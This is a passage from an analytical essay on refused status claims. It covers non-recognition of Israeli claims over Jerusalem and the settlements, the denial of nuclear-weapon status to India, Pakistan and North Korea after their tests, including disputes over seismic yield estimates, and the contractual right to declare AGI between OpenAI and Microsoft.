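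The 2017 resolution called on states not to open embassies in Jerusalem, and the votes on it were a fair guide to which states would later do so. Papua New Guinea is the only state that voted for the resolution and then opened an embassy there. Its prime minister, James Marape, said that Israel would pay for the embassy for the first two years. Of the thirteen states that moved their embassies out of Jerusalem in 1980, only Guatemala and Colombia have embassies there now.

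Several of these governments stood to gain something that had little to do with the city's legal status. Kosovo and Somaliland both struggle to get recognition from other states. Israel recognised Kosovo in the deal that brought Kosovo's embassy to Jerusalem, and in December 2025 became the first country to recognise Somaliland. Colombia's new president, Abelardo de la Espriella, was repairing relations that his predecessor, Gustavo Petro, had broken off over the war in Gaza. The two countries had reinstated their free trade agreement the day before the embassy opened, according to Xinhua's *Colombia opens embassy in Jerusalem* (2026), and the Colombian foreign minister talked mostly about security and trade at the ceremony.

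A new government can reverse a decision made for such reasons. Paraguay's embassy in Jerusalem lasted less than four months in 2018 before a new president withdrew it, and Israel responded by closing its own embassy in Paraguay. A later president moved the embassy back to Jerusalem. Australia recognised West Jerusalem as Israel's capital in December 2018 but kept its embassy in Tel Aviv, and a new government cancelled the recognition in October 2022.

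Protests have continued, with Resolution 478 as their main legal basis. *Colombia's Jerusalem embassy move draws ire* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the foreign ministers of Pakistan and eighteen other countries told Colombia that recognising Jerusalem as Israel's capital was null and void, and asked it to reverse its decision. They announced no penalty. According to *Arab League condemns Nauru's opening of embassy in occupied Jerusalem* (2026), from the Palestinian news agency WAFA, the League said the embassy did not alter the city's legal status or create any right for Israel, but warned that such moves could encourage Israel to consolidate its control. Even if an embassy is worth nothing as evidence of title, a government may take it as a sign that it can continue as before without serious consequences.

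### An obligation without real substance?

A request to move an embassy is easy to understand, but it is much less clear what non-recognition requires of a government that has no embassy in Jerusalem and has already condemned Israel's actions. This became a serious legal question in July 2004, when the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the barrier that Israel was building, largely inside the West Bank. Israel said the barrier was a temporary defence against attacks and did not change the status of the land. The judges thought it could create a *fait accompli* that might become permanent, which would amount to annexation in practice. They held that the construction was unlawful and, by 13 votes to 2, that all states were obliged not to recognise the resulting situation or help maintain it.

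One of the two dissenters on that point, the Dutch judge Pieter Kooijmans, agreed that the barrier was unlawful but could not see what a duty not to recognise it required states to do. States could refuse to recognise the status Iraq had claimed in Kuwait, but the barrier was a physical structure. The General Assembly had already condemned it by 144 votes, and hardly anyone but Israel maintained that it was lawful. Kooijmans concluded that the duty not to recognise it was "an obligation without real substance", though he did not say this of the duty to give no aid.

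Stefan Talmon, a German international lawyer, turned the judge's phrase into a question in the title of a 2006 essay. His answer, in substance, was that it depends on what the wrongdoer claims. If a state claims sovereignty over territory, or an unlawfully created entity claims to be a state, others can withhold the rights that go with that status. Without such a claim, there is little for them to withhold, and other rules have to address the breach. This explains why the Council could be so specific in 1980 about a law naming a capital, while the Court had difficulty being specific about a wall in 2004.

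One reply comes from another judge in the 2004 case, Rosalyn Higgins, who thought it self-evident that third parties should neither recognise nor assist an illegal situation, and saw no need for an elaborate theory of the duty. Lauterpacht had argued in the 1940s that non-recognition was "the minimum of resistance" that law-abiding states could offer, and that it was useful because it continuously challenged the wrong. On that view, refusing recognition can matter even when it does not change a government's daily conduct, because silence might eventually be taken as consent. This seems right, but a duty is weak if a government can meet it by repeating a sentence once a year. A stronger reply would have to name specific things that governments must stop doing.

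In December 2016, in the last weeks of the Obama administration, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2334 by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The Council repeated that the settlements had no legal validity and said that it would not recognise changes to the lines of 4 June 1967, including in Jerusalem, unless the parties agreed on them. It also called on all states to distinguish, "in their relevant dealings", between the territory of Israel and the territories occupied since 1967. The Council did not say which dealings were relevant, and it is as doubtful as it was in 1980 whether "calls upon" binds states. But a government could apply the distinction to a tariff, a research grant or a treaty, and some governments were already doing so.

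Trade preferences are the clearest example. In 2010 the European Union's Court of Justice held that goods made in West Bank settlements did not qualify for the lower duties in the EU's agreement with Israel. Britain applies the same rule under its own agreement. In October 2025 a minister said that Britain did not recognise the settlements as part of Israel and that their goods were "therefore not entitled" to preferences, according to Parallel Parliament's *Israel* (2025). The ordinary duty applies because the agreement covers Israel and the settlements are not in Israel. This is non-recognition without any added penalty, so Kooijmans's objection does not hold for every part of the occupation.

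### The opinion of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the International Court of Justice went much further than it had in 2004. It held by 11 votes to 4 that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory, including East Jerusalem, was itself unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. It also found that Israel's policies amounted to annexing large parts of the territory. That finding matters a good deal under Talmon's test, because annexation is the kind of claim that other states can refuse to recognise.

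The Court then held, by 12 votes to 3, that all states must refuse to recognise the situation as lawful and must not help to maintain it. The detailed duties on treaties and economic dealings closely follow the Namibia opinion, and the Court also told states to draw the distinction that the Council had asked for in Resolution 2334. It went further on trade. According to a motion by UK MPs, governments must also take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps to maintain the occupation, which is more demanding because it concerns what they allow private companies to do. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution ES-10/24 by 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions, asking states to take steps towards ending imports from the settlements.

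The Court also told states that their diplomatic missions in Israel must not imply recognition of its unlawful presence in the occupied territory. This would plainly rule out an embassy in East Jerusalem. It has less effect on Colombia's, which is in the city centre on the western side. Israel has held that side since 1948, so the objection to the embassy depends mainly on Resolution 478 and on the older idea of a special status for the whole city. A government could try to say, as Trump did in 2017, that it has taken no position on the boundary. Other states may have reason to doubt this, because Israel itself makes no distinction between west and east.

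An advisory opinion does not bind states the way a judgment between two parties does, although the duties the Court described may bind them independently of the opinion. Some governments were slow even to say whether they agreed with it. In a motion on the opinion's second anniversary, UK Parliament's *International Court of Justice's July 2024 Advisory Opinion* (2026), 59 MPs regretted that ministers had still not given an assessment of it.

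### The settlement trade bans of September 2026

Britain responded on 8 September 2026, when the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the House of Commons that the UK government had independently judged Israel's continued occupation unlawful, in line with the Court's opinion. He added, "We're banning the import of goods from illegal settlements" (Washington Examiner, *UK implements restrictions on trade to Israeli settlements in West Bank*, 2026).

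On the same day, twelve foreign ministers issued a joint statement, which Global Affairs Canada published as *Joint Statement of the Foreign Ministers of Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Iceland* (2026). The twelve confirmed that they intended to restrict trade in settlement goods, intended to support European restrictions, or were actively considering such measures. Only Britain, France and Canada undertook in the statement to bring forward new national bans. The table combines details from Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) and an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *UK government defends decision to ban trade with Israeli settlements* (2026).

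| Government | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spain | Ban on imports and related advertising already in force |
| Netherlands | Ban on import, purchase, sale and intermediary services, due to start on 22 September |
| Belgium | Import ban decided; draft rules approved in July |
| Ireland | Draft law to ban imports approved |
| Norway | Proposed ban on imports and exports, out for public consultation |
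| United Kingdom | Ban on goods and many services announced, to take effect in up to nine months |
| France, Canada | National bans promised |
| Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Poland, Portugal, Sweden | Support for further action |

The Netherlands and Belgium were not among the twelve, and the European Union as a whole had no ban. Britain's announcement was the most detailed of the new ones. Besides goods, it was to cover finance, construction, infrastructure, real estate and advertising for the settlements. More than two months later, the measures were still not in force. A minister replied to UK Parliament's *House of Commons written question 43220* (2026) on 20 November that the government would bring in the new regime "at the earliest opportunity".

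These bans differ in kind from withholding a tariff preference. A settlement factory that loses the preference can still sell to British customers if it pays the duty, whereas a ban keeps its goods out altogether. The legal basis also changes, from refusing to treat the settlements as Israeli to refusing to help keep them going. Supporters tend to play this difference down. *Banning UK trade with illegal Israeli settlements is long overdue* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, calls a ban a natural extension of existing British policy. DW reported that the office of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, described the British measures as "demonstrating non-recognition of the unlawful situation". Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited Resolution 2334 in *Qatar Welcomes UK Trade Ban on Israeli Settlement Goods* (2026).

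Israel retaliated at once. Sa'ar ordered the closure of the British consulate in East Jerusalem, expelled British representatives from a joint centre monitoring the ceasefire in Gaza, and ended British training of the Palestinian Authority's security forces. Britain does not recognise Israeli sovereignty in East Jerusalem, but Israel could close the consulate because it controls the area. The loss of training also hurt Palestinians. In the Namibia opinion, the Court had worried that non-recognition might harm the people it was meant to protect, but it had in mind harm caused by the states withholding recognition, not reprisals by the state whose claims they rejected.

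### What the refusals have achieved

Critics of non-recognition can point to the growth of the settlements. Fewer than 20,000 settlers lived in the West Bank outside East Jerusalem in 1980, and more than 450,000 did by 2023. Governments that had always refused to recognise the settlements now concede that this was not enough. *Foreign Secretary Oral Statement on Israel-Palestine* (Miliband, 2026) describes a "deeply painful contrast" between Britain's professed commitment to two states and the reality on the ground. In a Commons debate recorded in Beyond the Vote's *Israeli Settlements*, an MP said that Conservative and Labour governments had called the settlements illegal for decades, yet things were "worse than ever". The debate came after Israel approved almost 3,500 homes in E1, a project that would effectively cut the West Bank in two.

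This is strong evidence that non-recognition did not stop the building. It is weaker evidence that non-recognition had no effect, because nobody knows how much Israel would have built or annexed if other states had accepted each step. One episode suggests that acceptance by other states does matter. In August 2020 Netanyahu suspended a plan to annex parts of the West Bank, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to establish relations with Israel. He gave up a formal claim, at least for a time, to gain those relations, but the settlements remained in place.

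The economic benefits that states have withheld are small. An MP quoted in *MPs demand that the UK Government bans trade and services*, published by Caabu, which campaigns on British policy in the Middle East, argued that the tariff charges mean nothing because Israel gives companies millions in grants to cover the costs of operating in a settlement. She also said that exporters routinely mislabel settlement goods or mix them into other supplies. She wanted a full ban, but even that may not do much, since the settlements export little apart from farm produce. The Associated Press expected the British move to have a limited economic impact and called it a symbolic expression of displeasure. The ban on services could matter more than the ban on goods if it keeps lenders and builders away, but that will depend on how many British firms were already involved. Britain's chief rabbi, Ephraim Mirvis,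 accused the government of "gesture politics" that would strengthen the extremists it wanted to weaken.

Few states have followed the United States, which recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital nine years ago. Since then, only seven other UN members have put embassies there, none of them large European states. It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the Security Council's resolution and how much from trade with Arab countries or domestic opinion. The resolution at least gives reluctant governments a respectable reason to refuse, and it means that those that move their embassies have to justify doing so. Recent embassy openings suggest that small states that want something from Israel find the move easier to justify than they once did.

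Supporters of recognition argue that the refusals were always a pretence. Trump said as much in 2017, and i24NEWS introduced its report on Nauru's embassy with a quotation telling the islanders that they had "recognized what we all know to be the truth". But the dispute has always been about Israel's title to the whole city, not about where its government sits, and an embassy is no evidence of title. Israel has also offered money, embassies and recognition of its own to governments willing to open embassies in Jerusalem, which it would have had no reason to do if their recognition merely acknowledged a fact.

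Refusing to recognise an annexation can preserve a legal claim for decades without returning the land. The best-known example is the Baltic states. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and the United States refused to recognise the annexation for 51 years. Throughout that time, Baltic diplomats in Washington continued to represent governments that no longer controlled their countries. Non-recognition did not end the Soviet occupation, but when Soviet power collapsed for other reasons in 1991, the three could resume their independence as existing states rather than found new ones. Syria and the Palestinians still hold similar claims, whose value depends on whether Israel ever negotiates over the land or loses control of it.

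## Nuclear tests in India, Pakistan and North Korea: real capability, refused status

In May 1998 India announced that it had set off five nuclear devices under the Rajasthan desert. Pakistan announced its own tests later that month, and North Korea announced one in October 2006. The facts in Jerusalem and on the Golan Heights had been public, so governments argued about their legal effect. The announcement of a nuclear test is also a claim about physics, and seismologists thousands of kilometres away could check part of it without anyone's permission. The Security Council refused all three countries the status of a nuclear-weapon state, regardless of the size of their explosions.

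### A status with a closing date

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire it, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty text published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967.

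The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India described its first test, in 1974, as peaceful, but it came seven years too late to count, whatever its purpose. Changing the date would require amending the treaty, and any of the five can block an amendment.

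The treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status is arbitrary, and several governments complained about it when the Council debated the South Asian tests. Gambia's delegate said that nobody could justify one set of rules for some states and another for the rest. Canada's delegate gave the best reason for keeping the date, arguing that if the list of nuclear-weapon states grew to seven, other countries would want to join it. Giving the status to any state that carried out a test would reward the spread of nuclear weapons, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

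The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state applies only for the purposes of the treaty, which India and Pakistan had never joined. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament in May 1998 that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that this was not a status for others to grant. He was right in the ordinary sense of the words, but India did not meet the treaty's definition and could not come to meet it, because it had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

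### Resolutions 1172 and 1718

On 6 June 1998 the Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*. In paragraph 11 it recalled that under the NPT "India or Pakistan cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State". In 1980 the Council had decided not to recognise Israel's law on Jerusalem, but in 1998 it only had to restate the treaty's definition.

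The rest of the resolution was about conduct. The Council condemned the tests and demanded that there be no more. It called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons, not to deploy any, and to stop producing plutonium and enriched uranium for them. It also urged them to join the NPT and the treaty banning nuclear tests "without delay and without conditions". Since they could join the NPT only as states without nuclear weapons, this amounted to asking them to disarm. The Council only encouraged other governments to prevent exports that could help either weapons programme, and it imposed no sanctions.

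Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, replied that India's tests had left his country no choice. According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), he dismissed the resolution as an attempt by the five official nuclear powers to legitimise their own arsenals, and said the Council had ignored other nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. The delegate of the United Arab Emirates named Israel as one such state.

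Resolution 1718, also unanimous, followed on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea said it had carried out a nuclear test. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. In the preamble, the United Nations Security Council (2006) recalled that the country could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Using its enforcement powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council demanded that North Korea conduct no more nuclear tests or missile launches, retract its withdrawal and readmit inspectors, and it decided that the country must abandon all its nuclear weapons. All UN members had to stop supplying North Korea with heavy arms, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods, and freeze the assets of people and companies behind the programmes. UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test* reported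 that North Korea's representative totally rejected the resolution and called the Council's action gangster-like.

In 1998 the Security Council condemned "the nuclear tests conducted by" India and Pakistan. In 2006 it was more careful about the facts and referred to a test that North Korea had "claimed" or "proclaimed". The US government did not publicly confirm a nuclear explosion until two days after the Council voted to impose sanctions. The Council could act before then because a test in 2006, real or not, could not confer the status of a nuclear-weapon state, and because it justified the sanctions by the tension that the claimed test had caused.

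### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock and sends compression waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the size of these waves at many stations, correct for distance, and average the results into a magnitude. They then estimate the yield, the energy released, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Garwin and von Hippel, in *A Technical Analysis*, give an approximate formula for hard, stable rock like that of Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic:

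magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An explosion of 4 kilotons should therefore produce a magnitude of about 4.9, while a magnitude of 4.2 implies a yield of a little under half a kiloton. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.5 in the magnitude makes the yield estimate wrong by a factor of about 4.6.

The type of rock and the depth of the explosion add more uncertainty. The same bomb makes a stronger signal in hard rock than in soft, so the constant 4.45 does not hold everywhere. American seismologists learned this from Soviet tests under a treaty that capped yields at 150 kilotons. Some of them used a formula calibrated in Nevada and estimated 300 to 500 kilotons, which would have meant that Moscow was cheating. Joint experiments later supported yields near 150 kilotons. Instruments close to the explosion and chemical analysis of the debris give much more accurate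 estimates, but usually only the country that carried out the test has this data.

### The yields announced in 1998

India said it had exploded a 43-kiloton hydrogen bomb, a 12-kiloton fission bomb and a much smaller device on 11 May, and two very small ones on 13 May. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, checked the Indian and Pakistani announcements against records from 22 stations. He concluded that both governments had overstated their yields by a factor of about four, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*.

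| Test | Announced yield | Wallace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | About 55 kilotons | 10 to 15 kilotons |
| India, 13 May | 0.8 kilotons | No explosion detected |
| Pakistan, 28 May | 40 to 45 kilotons | 9 to 12 kilotons |
| Pakistan, 30 May | 15 to 18 kilotons | 4 to 6 kilotons |

Other outsiders also estimated a low yield for 11 May. Scientists at the US weapons laboratories put it at 15 to 25 kilotons, according to Physics Today (1998). Brian Barker and colleagues put it at 9 to 16 kilotons in a paper in *Science*.

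In *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran*, the Indian weapons scientists Sikka, Roy and colleagues (1998) defended their figure of 58 kilotons on two main grounds. First, they said the two large devices had gone off together in shafts a kilometre apart on an east-west line, so their waves partly cancelled out except to the north and south. The published magnitudes of 5.0 to 5.2 were therefore too low, and they put the true figure at about 5.4. Second, they argued that the rock at Pokhran, the test site, transmits a weaker signal than the rock at the Soviet sites, so the constant in the formula relating magnitude to yield should be about 4.05.

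The second argument accounts for most of the increase in the estimated yield. With the Novaya Zemlya formula, raising the magnitude from 5.2 to 5.4 increases the yield only from 10 to about 18 kilotons. Lowering the constant to 4.05 then roughly triples it. But the Indian scientists got that constant from their own 1974 test, which they put at 12 to 13 kilotons, so their newer estimate depends on that figure being correct.

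Douglas (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, tested this by comparing recordings of the 1974 and 1998 tests at twelve stations. If the 1974 yield was 13 kilotons, the 1998 yield was at most about 40 kilotons. One Indian estimate for 1974 was only 8 kilotons, which would lower the maximum to about 25. Surface waves gave an estimate of 15 to 20 kilotons. Douglas also rejected the argument about waves cancelling out, and concluded that the 1998 yield was closer to 20 kilotons than 60. Sikka and colleagues were right that foreigners can misjudge a test site, as the Soviet case had shown, but the evidence still favours a much smaller explosion than India announced.

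The lack of a seismic signal on 13 May is harder to interpret. The station at Nilore in Pakistan, some 740 kilometres away, detected none, and Barker and colleagues inferred that any explosion had been smaller than 30 to 300 tons. Sikka and colleagues replied that this limit depended on the low yield assumed for 11 May. Using their own figure for that day raised it to between 100 and 1,000 tons, so a test of the 800 tons India announced might have gone undetected. The operators of the seismic network put the limit at only 10 to 20 tons.

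Seismology also could not settle whether India had a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off a second, fusion stage. Wallace thought 10 to 15 kilotons too small for a full test of one. Ray Kidder, a former American weapons designer, objected that a low yield does not rule one out. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had directed preparations at the test site, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had yielded much less than India claimed. Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009), by the weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis, accepts that the device probably fizzled but notes that Indian insiders who said so were arguing for more tests. Santhanam's statement calls for caution because he wanted India to stay out of the test ban, but it agrees with what seismologists abroad had been saying for eleven years.

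### North Korea's small explosion

North Korea reportedly told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons. The US Geological Survey measured a magnitude of 4.2, which suggested a much smaller yield. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, estimated 0.4 kilotons, with a 95 percent probability that the yield was below 1 kiloton. South Korea's geological institute estimated 0.55 kilotons. A later analysis, described by Arms Control Wonk (2011), estimated yield and depth together and found that 0.9 kilotons at 200 metres fitted the signal best. Russia's defence minister gave a much higher estimate of 5 to 15 kilotons.

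Unlike the largest tests of 1998, an explosion this small raised doubts about whether it was nuclear at all. Garwin and von Hippel calculated that 500 tons of a cheap mining explosive would fill only the last 60 metres of a tunnel three metres high and wide, and the seismic data alone could not rule that out. Air samples could show whether the explosion was nuclear, because splitting plutonium produces radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that seeps through cracks in the rock and does not wash out in rain. One of these forms loses half its atoms in about five days and another in about ten hours, so the ratio between them shows roughly when the fission took place.

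On 16 October the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006) announced that air samples collected on 11 October contained radioactive debris, which it said confirmed that North Korea had set off a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton. A monitoring station at Yellowknife in Canada provided independent evidence when it detected extra xenon two weeks after the test, according to Science News.

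Whether the test succeeded depends on what its designers intended, which seismometers cannot measure. Officials in Pyongyang told a visiting American delegation that it was fully successful. The delegation included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, who could not meet the weapon's designers. His *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (2006) quotes Chinese specialists who said that getting 1 kiloton after aiming for 4 would be "successful, but not perfect". Garwin and von Hippel thought that a yield far below the design left North Korea with little reason to trust its stockpile.

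### Treating the weapons as real

Whether the claims were factually true, the first question an outsider can ask, had a mixed answer in these cases. Nuclear explosions had taken place, but they were probably smaller than the governments said, and India may not have carried out all five that it announced. The answer to the second question, whether the tests earned the status claimed, was no, because an explosion of any size would not have qualified these countries. Other governments still had to decide how to deal with three more countries that could set off a nuclear explosion.

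Most of the governments that refused to recognize these countries as nuclear-weapon states acted as though the weapons would work. The UN Security Council urged India and Pakistan to avoid threatening military movements in the same resolution that refused them that status. In the debate on the resolution, Ukraine said that if the crisis worsened, it would ask the nuclear powers what their promises to protect Ukraine now meant. When Wallace's figures came out, an unnamed State Department official told the Los Angeles Times, "What is important to us is that there were tests by both sides." Physics Today's *Studying the North Korean blast* reported that Japan was reassessing its military spending after the North Korean test, even though most experts thought the device had failed.

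This was prudent, because a bomb of only 1 kiloton could kill people across about a square mile, and Hecker estimated that North Korea had separated enough plutonium before the test for six to eight bombs. According to the American Geophysical Union's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests*, yields rose from around 1 kiloton in 2006 to around 20 in 2016 and roughly 250 in 2017. A government that had treated the first test's failure as proof that North Korea was harmless would have lost years of preparation. Neither the first test nor the 250-kiloton one brought North Korea closer to meeting the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

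### The exemption for India in 2008

Exporting governments formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states were exempt from this condition. India kept its military plants closed to inspectors, so it could buy very little.

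On 6 September 2008, after hard lobbying by the United States, the group's 45 members exempted India from the condition. India had promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It did not have to join the NPT, give up its weapons or stop making material for new ones. India gained much of the civilian trade open to the five official nuclear powers, but it was still not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

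Supporters, including the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that more than three decades of exclusion had not disarmed India and that inspectors would now see more of its programme. Under India's plan, 14 of its 22 power reactors would come under inspection. Supporters also pointed out that India, unlike Pakistan, had not been the source of a black market in bomb technology, and that it badly needed electricity.

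One objection was that the inspections would cover only the facilities India chose to call civilian. India was short of uranium, and every ton it imported for power stations could free a ton of its own for bombs. Critics also thought the deal was unfair to countries that had renounced nuclear weapons partly in return for access to nuclear trade, since India now had both the weapons and the trade. Pakistan wanted the same terms and did not get them, but China later sold it more reactors.

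Lewis opposed a "clean" exemption mainly because of the seismic evidence. If the hydrogen bomb of 1998 had fizzled, India would need further tests to make one that worked. The members included a procedure for consulting one another if India tested again. Trade would not end automatically in that case, although American law required the United States to stop its own cooperation. The yield was directly relevant to what suppliers should ask in return, even though it had been irrelevant to India's status.

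The case for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India was stronger on inspections than on disarmament. The exemption let inspectors into plants they had not been able to enter, but left India free to enlarge its arsenal. India had not tested again by the end of 2024, so it was still unknown how the suppliers would respond to a test. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China objected that members should belong to the NPT. India could therefore still buy under the group's rules but had no vote on them.

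## OpenAI's right to declare artificial general intelligence, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's first contract with Microsoft, its biggest outside investor, excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off from its most advanced technology by declaring that it had built AGI. By April 2026 OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on such a declaration. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had similarly separated trade from a disputed status in 2008, when it let India buy reactors and fuel without making it a nuclear-weapon state.

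| Terms | Who could declare AGI | Who could contest it | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft, by suing | Microsoft's licence |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board | Microsoft, by suing or by rejecting the method for a new profit test | Microsoft's licence and exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | An expert panel | Revenue share, exclusive rights, access to research methods |
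| April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | No payments; possibly access to research methods |

### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

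The exclusion of AGI fitted OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit controlled the new for-profit arm, and OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would control it and no commercial partner would have a claim to it.

OpenAI had two definitions of AGI, and the contract used the one in its 2018 Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 announcement described a more ambitious system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system could meet the Charter's definition by being better than most people at ordinary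 jobs, without coming close to the standard in the announcement. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company.

The Charter's definition is much harder to apply than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date, because two honest assessors could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system was AGI. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most of what employers pay for. The humans a system must outperform could be average workers or the best in their field. It is unclear whether a system would qualify if it did every desk job well but could not lay bricks, or if it needed a person to check its work every day.

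### The board as judge

OpenAI gave its nonprofit's board the right to declare AGI. "The board determines when we've attained AGI," the company wrote on an earlier version of its website, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. In the same passage, reproduced by Fanatical Futurist (2023), OpenAI wrote that its licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Microsoft had no seat on the board. The Information reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and that the only risk to this access was the board's power to end it early.

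In November 2023 OpenAI's board showed that it could act without Microsoft. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft learned of this 10 to 15 minutes before he did, according to court records that GeekWire examined. Altman returned four days later with a new board. During those four days, Microsoft's executives commented on candidates for the new board, and its technology chief responded to one name with "Strong strong no". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that OpenAI could have ignored these suggestions. Influence over the board's membership is some protection against an unwelcome declaration, but Microsoft had it only because OpenAI was in a crisis and Altman's side asked for advice.

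Accounts differ on what Microsoft thought of the clause when it signed. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some executives had never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse. Both accounts may be true of different executives. By 2025 Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI in bad faith. Nadella said in a podcast that February, "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking."

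Microsoft could have sued over a bad-faith declaration, but a court would then have had to decide what the definition of AGI meant. The judge in Musk's case could avoid that problem because Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. She told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, The Information reported. In a dispute over whether OpenAI had built AGI, the technical question would have been hard to leave out.

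### A test in dollars

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test, called "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this, so for the first time it could object before a declaration as well as in court afterwards.

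The programmer Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that put the profits investors were entitled to at about $100 billion, most of it Microsoft's. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) took the $92 billion figure from planning documents that came out in court. GeekWire reported that, according to a footnote in one of those documents, the sum would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. If the test for artificial general intelligence followed the investors' entitlement, the threshold would have kept rising while OpenAI tried to reach it.

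In The Decoder's account, the AI only had to be *capable* of generating $100 billion in profits, but many readers took the report to mean that AGI would arrive when OpenAI had earned that much. On that reading, Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", since OpenAI had never made a profit. A threshold based on potential profits is easier to reach than one based on actual profits, but it is harder to check because it requires a forecast of prices, costs and competitors. Profit is also a poor measure of generality. A system that only designed drugs might be worth $100 billion, and a far more general one might earn little if rivals gave away something similar.

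It is unclear whether the profit test replaced the Charter's definition. The Information wrote that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI's systems could make these profits, while The Decoder describes the new test as an expansion of the original clause. The difference mattered to Microsoft because, if the original clause still stood, the board could have declared AGI under the Charter's wording and avoided the test that needed Microsoft's approval. Only the text of the 2023 agreement would settle this, and the public knows about that agreement mainly from press reports.

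### The expert panel

Microsoft was able to force a change to the AGI clause because the 2019 terms gave it an effective veto over any restructuring of OpenAI. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of 2025. In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding approval of the conversion in order to get the clause removed.

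In the settlement of 28 October 2025 the companies kept the clause but weakened it. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's new stake in OpenAI at 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. From then on, OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The consequences of AGI were now different for each of Microsoft's rights:

- Its licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI.
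- Its access to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put at roughly 20 percent, would continue until the panel verified AGI.
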